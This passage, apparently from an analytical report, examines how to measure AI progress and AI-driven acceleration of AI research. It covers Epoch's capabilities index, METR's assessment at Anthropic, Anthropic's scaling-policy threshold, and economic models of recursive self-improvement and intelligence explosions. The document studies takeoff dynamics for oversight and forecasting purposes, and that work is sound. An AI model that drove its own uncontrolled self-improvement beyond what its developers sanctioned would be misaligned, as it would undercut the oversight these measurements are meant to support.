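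Epoch AI scales its capabilities index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch finds that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best other models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval covers more than five months of progress at 14 points a year, so the index is too coarse to confirm a sudden acceleration from one release. The website Globaia gives a later figure of 174, but it starts GPT-4 at 122 where Epoch's table has 126, so the two may not share a scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study at Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate.

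The index rises linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially, although both describe largely the same models. The index gains 14 points a year and the horizon doubles roughly three times a year, so one doubling corresponds to about five points. Whether progress is steady or explosive therefore depends on which measure one uses. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle the question, because none has units that always represent the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming.

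Lewis is right about the shape of the curve, since smoothly relabelling the axis can turn a straight line into a curve. But relabelling cannot produce a sudden bend at one date, and both the index and the time horizon became steeper in 2024. Epoch AI looked for such a bend in four metrics and found it in three, around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their training on that kind of work, so the acceleration may be narrower than a general index suggests. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

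A high score does not guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. All six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Jumps above the trend

A discontinuity is a jump of years of progress at once, as opposed to a bend, which is a change in the pace of progress. To measure the size of a discontinuity, AI Impacts fits a trend to a technology's past record and calculates how long it would have taken to reach the new level at the old rate.

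AI Impacts applied this method to nearly forty historical trends and found ten events in which at least one measure jumped by more than a century's worth of progress. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern* and the first nuclear weapons. Large jumps therefore do happen, though uncommonly, but the survey doesn't give a base rate because AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

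Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the measure. In explosive energy per kilogram, which matters for how much destructive power one aircraft can carry, nuclear weapons represented a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

A made-up example from lighting shows how a jump in one technology may not show up in a wider trend. Suppose LEDs produce 10 lumens per watt and improve by 10% a year, until a new material takes them to 80 lumens per watt in a single year. This would have taken about 22 years at the old rate, so LED efficiency is now about 21 years ahead of its trend. But fluorescent tubes already produce 78 lumens per watt and improve by 3% a year, so they reach 80 at the same time. Someone who buys the most efficient lamp each year sees only the usual 3% improvement.

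For AI, the wider trend is how well a task can be done by the best available person or machine. If an AI translator goes from a tenth of a professional's ability to parity in one year, the best available translation is no better than before. This is only limited reassurance, because the wider trend stays smooth only if the new technology slows down at about the time it takes the lead. If LEDs kept multiplying their efficiency by eight every year, the trend for lighting as a whole would turn sharply upward the next year. So a smooth combined trend in the past is weak evidence about what will happen once AI is the best way of doing most research.

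The same method works on Epoch's figures. The highest score before September 2024 was 130. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the record, scored 136.6, which put it about ten months ahead of a trend of 6 points a year. But the record had risen by only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-mini was two years ahead of that slower trend. Both leads are far smaller than the jumps in the historical survey, though a year matters more in a field where models become obsolete within months.

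Another sign of a jump is a long delay before rivals catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no model released since had led for much more than three months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, likewise found somewhat faster progress in 2025 but no very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs. The record since GPT-4 looks more like fast, continuous progress than a series of jumps.

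### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed controlling the pace of AI by having developers agree on evolving limits to how far it may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

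A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring perplexity doesn't require timing humans on tasks, and it can still track progress after models have solved the hardest task in a benchmark. It is also well suited to a causal model, since it falls fairly predictably as training compute grows.

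Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

Gaming is a serious problem under a limit on perplexity, because developers would then want their models to look worse at prediction. A developer could halve the probability of every real word by mixing in nonsense, which would double the measured perplexity without changing how the model ranks the real words. An inspector with access to the model could catch that trick. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Such training rewards a model for completing tasks, so the model can become more capable without getting better at predicting ordinary text. It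 also produced the reasoning models whose scores on Epoch's index have risen more than twice as fast as those of other models, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the kind of progress that has recently been fastest.

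## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Capability scores show how fast AI is improving but not why. If AI is causing part of the improvement, the feedback loop behind many fast takeoff scenarios has already started, and researchers may be able to measure its strength before it has dramatic effects.

People often confuse four measures of AI's contribution to AI research. The first is the share of a company's new code that AI writes. The second is the share of research work that AI leads while people supervise. The third, labour uplift, is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers. The fourth, AI-attributable acceleration, is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. At a single company, AI could write 90% of the code, lead a quarter of the research and triple what researchers get done, yet speed up overall progress by only 50%.

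### Code, leadership and labour

Anthropic has published figures relevant to all four. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's October 2026 report on Anthropic's securities filing. The figures come from the company's own code records, and they don't measure how much more work gets done. If a programmer who used to type 100 lines a day now has AI type 90 of them, the AI share is 90% and output hasn't changed. If the programmer still types 100 lines and AI adds 900, the share is also 90%, but there is ten times as much code.

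Code per person is slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to the securities filing, the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures count the same thing, code output per person rose more than fivefold in one quarter, probably more because code became easier to produce than because the pace of research changed.

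Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Its own models rated the work. Their ratings of what counts as leading may differ from a person's, and may change when a new model does the rating. Anthropic also has some evidence about models' judgement from 129 moments when a researcher's choice had sent a session off course. It had various models propose a next step at each of these moments. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, the increase between models is more informative than either percentage.

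Labour uplift is harder to measure because it depends on what researchers would have achieved without AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that on one straightforward reading, a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood considered that very unlikely.

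Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, instead estimated labour uplift from the eightfold rise in code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that research output is the square root of code output multiplied by the square root of all other output. If code output rises eightfold and other output stays the same, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The estimate hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for other work. In that case, researchers would move their time to other work as coding got faster, so code output could only have risen eightfold if coding had become about 23 times faster. Researchers would then be about 2.75 times as productive.

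The value of the extra code matters more. Kwa's estimate falls to about two if AI uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough guess from an early trial, and speeds up unimportant code most. AI also does work nobody would otherwise have paid for. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have spent four years on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of the work it had chosen to do. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

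### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence on overall acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try for itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

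METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most, but not all, of the team held this view, and that it rested partly on evidence METR could not publish.

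The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty in the result.

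Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who saw only released models could have attributed the whole rise to one unusually good model.

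METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Suppose, in line with METR's central figures, that the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of that increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies progress by about 1.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important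 parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers have to trust METR about the cause, which is the most important question. METR criticised the redactions openly, while noting that such criticism could lead companies to deny it access in future.

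### Other explanations for the faster pace

A commenter offers a simpler account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that nostalgebraist updated after METR's report came out. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. If the same training method caused both speedups, Anthropic was catching up with a change OpenAI had already made. Nobody credits AI agents with the 2024 speedup, because they were too weak then. Each company sped up once, at different times, so the industry's leading edge has not doubled its pace twice.

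This is a strong objection to treating the bend itself as proof that AI is speeding up research. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But METR's 80% refers to the pace in October 2026. If both judgements are right, the early boost must have faded while help from AI grew enough to keep the total roughly steady. That could well have happened, since a new training method gives its easiest gains first. We can't confirm this from the published index, because the index would look much the same if the new method were still producing gains.

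One large model may also account for part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a one-off jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. A jump from building a bigger kind of model would not repeat every year. But some acceleration remains after the jump, and 1.63 is well within METR's range.

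### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra begins with the growth of effective compute, which comes from training compute and software. AI has not sped up the growth of training compute, so if total growth doubles, software must supply all of the increase. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must now supply three times as much as before. If it used to supply two-thirds, it must now supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the overall speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

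Her second step allows for the fact that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. She assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Quadrupling labour while experiment compute stays on its old path therefore only doubles the pace of software progress. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. The table shows how many times more labour is needed under different exponents.

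| Labour's exponent | Software progress 2 times faster | 2.5 times faster | 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Kwa takes the exponent of 0.55 from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, but applies it to all research progress, not just software. A labour uplift of 2.8 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. Cotra's figures are higher mainly because she treats the growth of training compute as a separate source of progress that AI does not speed up.

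The last step is to account for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to hold the new pace. Suppose that after some months of faster progress, each further gain takes 30% more research input than it would have on the old path. With an exponent of 0.5, the labour requirement rises by a factor of 1.3², or 1.69, from 6.3 to nearly 11. If each gain took twice as much input, the requirement would be about 25.

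Cotra estimates an uplift of about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. She likens it to giving researchers ten days for every day that passes outside, which she says would help much more than having ten times as many staff. She also notes that her figure is close to the result of informal emoji polls on Slack, in which Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave those polls very little weight. The match adds little support for her estimate, because small changes to her assumptions would have produced 5 or 25.

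The estimate also depends on the starting figure. When METR included all developers, it found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. If that figure applies to Anthropic and AI caused all of the increase, software progress needs to be only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring gives a labour uplift of 2.6 to 3.2 before accounting for diminishing returns, close to what Kwa inferred from the volume of code. Most of the gap between a threefold and a tenfold uplift therefore comes from disagreement about how fast capabilities are growing and how quickly good ideas run out. Surveying more researchers would not settle either question.

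### Self-reports and measurements

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust later surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

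METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Many developers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI, and people willing to do that get harder to find as AI gets more useful. The developers who expected AI to help them most were presumably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It also could not reliably measure the time spent on each task by developers who ran several AI agents at once.

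Surveys avoid that problem but have others. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had used a staff survey to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR thought the survey gave little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the questions offered too few levels of answer, and the framing could have influenced people. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence from outside the report.

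Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In METR's own survey (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR expects speed to increase more than value, since people may speed through tasks that matter little. Answers to a question about speed, like the one behind the twelvefold figure, are therefore likely to overstate labour uplift. On one question, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The increase is more believable than either estimate, provided that respondents exaggerated to the same degree for both dates.

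Another approach is to count results instead of measuring effort. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined public records of discoveries to see whether the pace had changed around the start of the year. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, at least 18 of them found by AI. Lists of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited grew much less. In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, which METR considered only weak evidence of acceleration.

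The records most like AI research showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI was credited with five contributions to that contest, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate. If AI had made every researcher ten times as productive, some of these records should have shown faster progress.

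METR gives several reasons why the records might have stayed flat. People have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for better algorithms, and some kinds of discovery may be harder for AI. Companies also have good reason to keep improvements in training secret, and contest volunteers lack Anthropic's unreleased models and its budget for running them. So the flat records are decent evidence that AI had not transformed algorithm research everywhere by August, but only weak evidence about what was happening inside one leading company.

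### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Measurement has practical consequences because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is responsible.

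Anthropic's statements have moved closer to the threshold during 2026. In April it said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August its public risk report put AI's effect at less than a factor of two, but Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident that the effect was below two, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa. METR calculated from that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its share-offering documents, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

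Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it only plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. It agrees that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Much of the dispute depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow in that period. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which could be higher than the average and so make the multiple smaller. However, the policy requires only that AI is a plausible explanation for the doubling, so a company could meet it even if AI's own contribution was nearer 1.7. Expecting a doubling is also enough, so Cotra has the better reading of the text if METR's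 central estimate is right. But METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published evidence can't show that progress has doubled, and a reported 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2.

### How these measures score

The table applies the same four tests as before. The last row covers public records of algorithmic efficiency, the discoveries closest to AI research.

| Measure | Changes early enough | People can observe it in time | Hard to game | Fits a causal model |
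|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Share of research led by AI | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Labour uplift in randomised trials | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| AI-attributable acceleration | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Public records of algorithmic efficiency | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |

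The share of code written by AI changes early, but it stops being useful once it gets close to 100%, as it nearly has at Anthropic. It also has no fixed relation to output, so forecasters can't use it in a model. Labour uplift fits well into a model in principle, but people who report their own uplift exaggerate it by an unknown amount.

Forecasters need to know AI-attributable acceleration most, but outsiders can measure it only when a company gives them access. The company also has reasons to prefer particular results. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR did its work while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Investors may like to hear that the pace of AI progress has doubled, but a safety policy that depends on the same number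 gives the company a reason to report a slightly lower one. Access like METR's makes the results harder to manipulate, particularly if evaluators fix the baseline and method before they see the next year's data.

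## How AI that improves AI could accelerate progress

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, but that measures the speedup at only one point in time. Whether progress keeps getting faster depends on a feedback loop in which better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, which then produce better software.

Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI that does everything the company's research staff used to do. The copies discover how to run the same AI on half the computing power, so the same chips now run 20,000 copies, which start looking for the next improvement. The company's research effort has doubled without any new chips or staff. Other discoveries would make each copy better instead of reducing the computing power it needs, for example by improving its research taste (its skill at choosing experiments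 and judging their results).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why machines that can design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so 20,000 copies could take longer to achieve the second halving than 10,000 took to achieve the first.

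### The condition for acceleration

The balance between these two effects depends on the returns to software research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If S is the level of software and R is all the research anyone has ever done on it, then

S = R^r

Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the amount of new research per month is proportional to S. To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a larger total, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. But at every stage of it, software is twice as good as at the same stage of the last doubling, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

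2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 59% more research than the last, but the AI workforce is twice as productive, so the doubling takes about 21% less time. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 169% more research, so even with twice the productivity, the doubling takes about 35% longer. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

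| Software level | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 | month 14 | month 12 | month 11 |
| 8 | month 25 | month 18 | month 15 |
| 32 | month 59 | month 30 | month 20 |
| 1,024 | month 321 | month 60 | month 26 |

Crossing the threshold at r = 1 has a gradual effect. Someone watching the first two or three doublings would struggle to tell r = 0.9 from r = 1.1, but the two diverge widely in the long run. Software reaches 1,024 in month 87 with r at 0.9, and in month 46 with r at 1.1.

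Economists often split r into two parts, using a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from this model, and so does *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which gives it as

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β is higher when good ideas run out faster. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, L is proportional to A, and the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

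r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the separate values of λ and β. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before. With λ = 1/2 and β = 1/3, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 11% less time, because the extra researchers get in each other's way.

### Where the equations stop working

In the column for r = 1.5, software efficiency doubles infinitely many times within 29 months, a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real. In the equations, the 20th doubling takes about two days and the 30th about five hours. Researchers would have to think of an improvement, test it and train a new model within those times. The equations also put no limit on efficiency, although any given computation requires some minimum number of operations.

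*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that physicists also treat an infinity in a model as a sign that some omitted factor must take over. The model could still be right about the earlier part of the curve. If that factor takes over only once software is a thousand times better, the equations would have been accurate for the two years before that.

The essay highlights generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, software can't become infinitely good by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. Suppose each generation takes a month, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and so on. After six months, capability has risen about two-million-fold. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date. A takeoff could therefore be extremely fast even if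 capability can't become infinite by a fixed date.

The model also leaves out a reason to expect faster progress. It assumes that every copy of an AI is equally clever and only the number of copies the chips can run grows, so it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. AIs doing research could also work on making their successors cleverer, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than increasing the number of copies.

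### Estimating r from past progress

The main attempt to find out whether r is above 1 is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both grow at steady rates, cumulative research grows as fast as annual research, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles per year divided by the number of times effort does. For example, if efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6.

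Eth and Davidson estimate software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measure research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They find that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. If so, the first AI able to do all AI research could lead to far more advanced AI within months, on the same chips.

Eth and Davidson also expect a jump in the pace of research that doesn't depend on r. Soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If the first doubling after that takes one month, software would be 32 times better in about ten months even with r at 0.7. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but the slowdown takes a while to matter. Showing that r is below 1 would therefore rule out continued acceleration,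 but not a year of very fast progress.

The estimate of r depends heavily on the growth rates used. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency grows between 1.5-fold a year, for small models, and 10-fold a year, for the whole process of building a leading model. Staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year in these estimates. The table shows the value of r for each combination.

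| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of the combinations give an r of 1 or more, but the values in the middle of the table are close enough to 1 that a modest error in either growth rate would change whether r is above or below 1. Counting only people also overstates r, because researchers have had increasing computing power for experiments. If each year staff doubled, computing power grew 3.3-fold and efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.2 if staff and computing power mattered equally, rather than the 1.6 implied by counting staff alone. All of these figures come from a period when people did the research, and nobody knows whether AIs doing the research will run out of good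 ideas at the same rate.

### When AI does only part of the research

The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Neither is true yet. Cunningham and colleagues build a series of models that allow for partial automation. For each, they ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would speed up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for any level of AI involvement in AI development, up to full autonomy.

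Their models use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In the simplest model, only people do research, and how easy it is to improve software depends on how good it already is. Progress accelerates without more researchers only if 1% better software raises the amount of improvement per month by more than 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1%, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

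The next model adds a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms made AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI raised monthly improvement by 0.5%, the loop's strength would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Progress accelerates by itself if this strength plus the direct effect of existing software is more than 1.

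In the later models, such an acceleration could be partial or brief. Adding data and the computing power needed for experiments to the model leaves the condition for acceleration unchanged, but the loop can weaken over time if either becomes scarce. Another version separates the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make it useful elsewhere. AI could then keep getting better at improving algorithms while the economy hardly changed. In a further version, AI can improve only some algorithms. If two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI improves one until it needs almost none, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress speeds up and then slows down, unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

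The last model adds a feedback loop through money, in which more capable AI earns more and the earnings pay for chips and data. This is plainly already happening within single companies, and it could accelerate progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To check whether the software loop is already self-sustaining, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must be greater than 1. The first is the return to research, r, which is about 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which is about 6.5 because Epoch's capabilities index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (4.5 points per doubling). The third is how much research effort rises with each point on the index,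 which must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% (a logarithmic rate that compounds to nearly 17%). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and assume that AI made little difference to research productivity then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers had become four times as productive in between, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. Staff probably overestimate their productivity, so the true figure is probably lower. Multiplying the three factors gives a little under 0.6, which is below the threshold.

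A loop this weak can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose the product is 0.5, and growth in staff and chips improves software by 1%. The better software then leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. AI has doubled the gain, but progress would still slow down if staff and chips stopped growing. So METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled isn't enough to show that the loop can sustain itself.

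The result is sensitive to figures that nobody has measured well. If r were 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth and a tripling of effort imply, the product would be about 1.2 and the loop would already be self-sustaining. With the same r but Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in productivity instead of a fourfold one, the product would be about 0.8. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became useful very quickly. If productivity rose to only 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and then to 4 times over the last six, the most recent gain would be about 16% per point in the same logarithmic terms, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

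They have "almost no evidence" about how research effort responds to capability, because studies of AI's effect on productivity don't measure how much capability rose. They also found no public data on what AI companies spend to run AI for their own research. That spending may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies could reduce the uncertainty with little effort by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

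In a note on METR's website about the paper, two of the economists wrote that acceleration could fizzle out for many reasons, but that the evidence for none of them was overwhelming. They call their calibration very loose and a first draft. The 15% threshold is most useful as a benchmark that a company could test each new model against.

### The AI Futures Model

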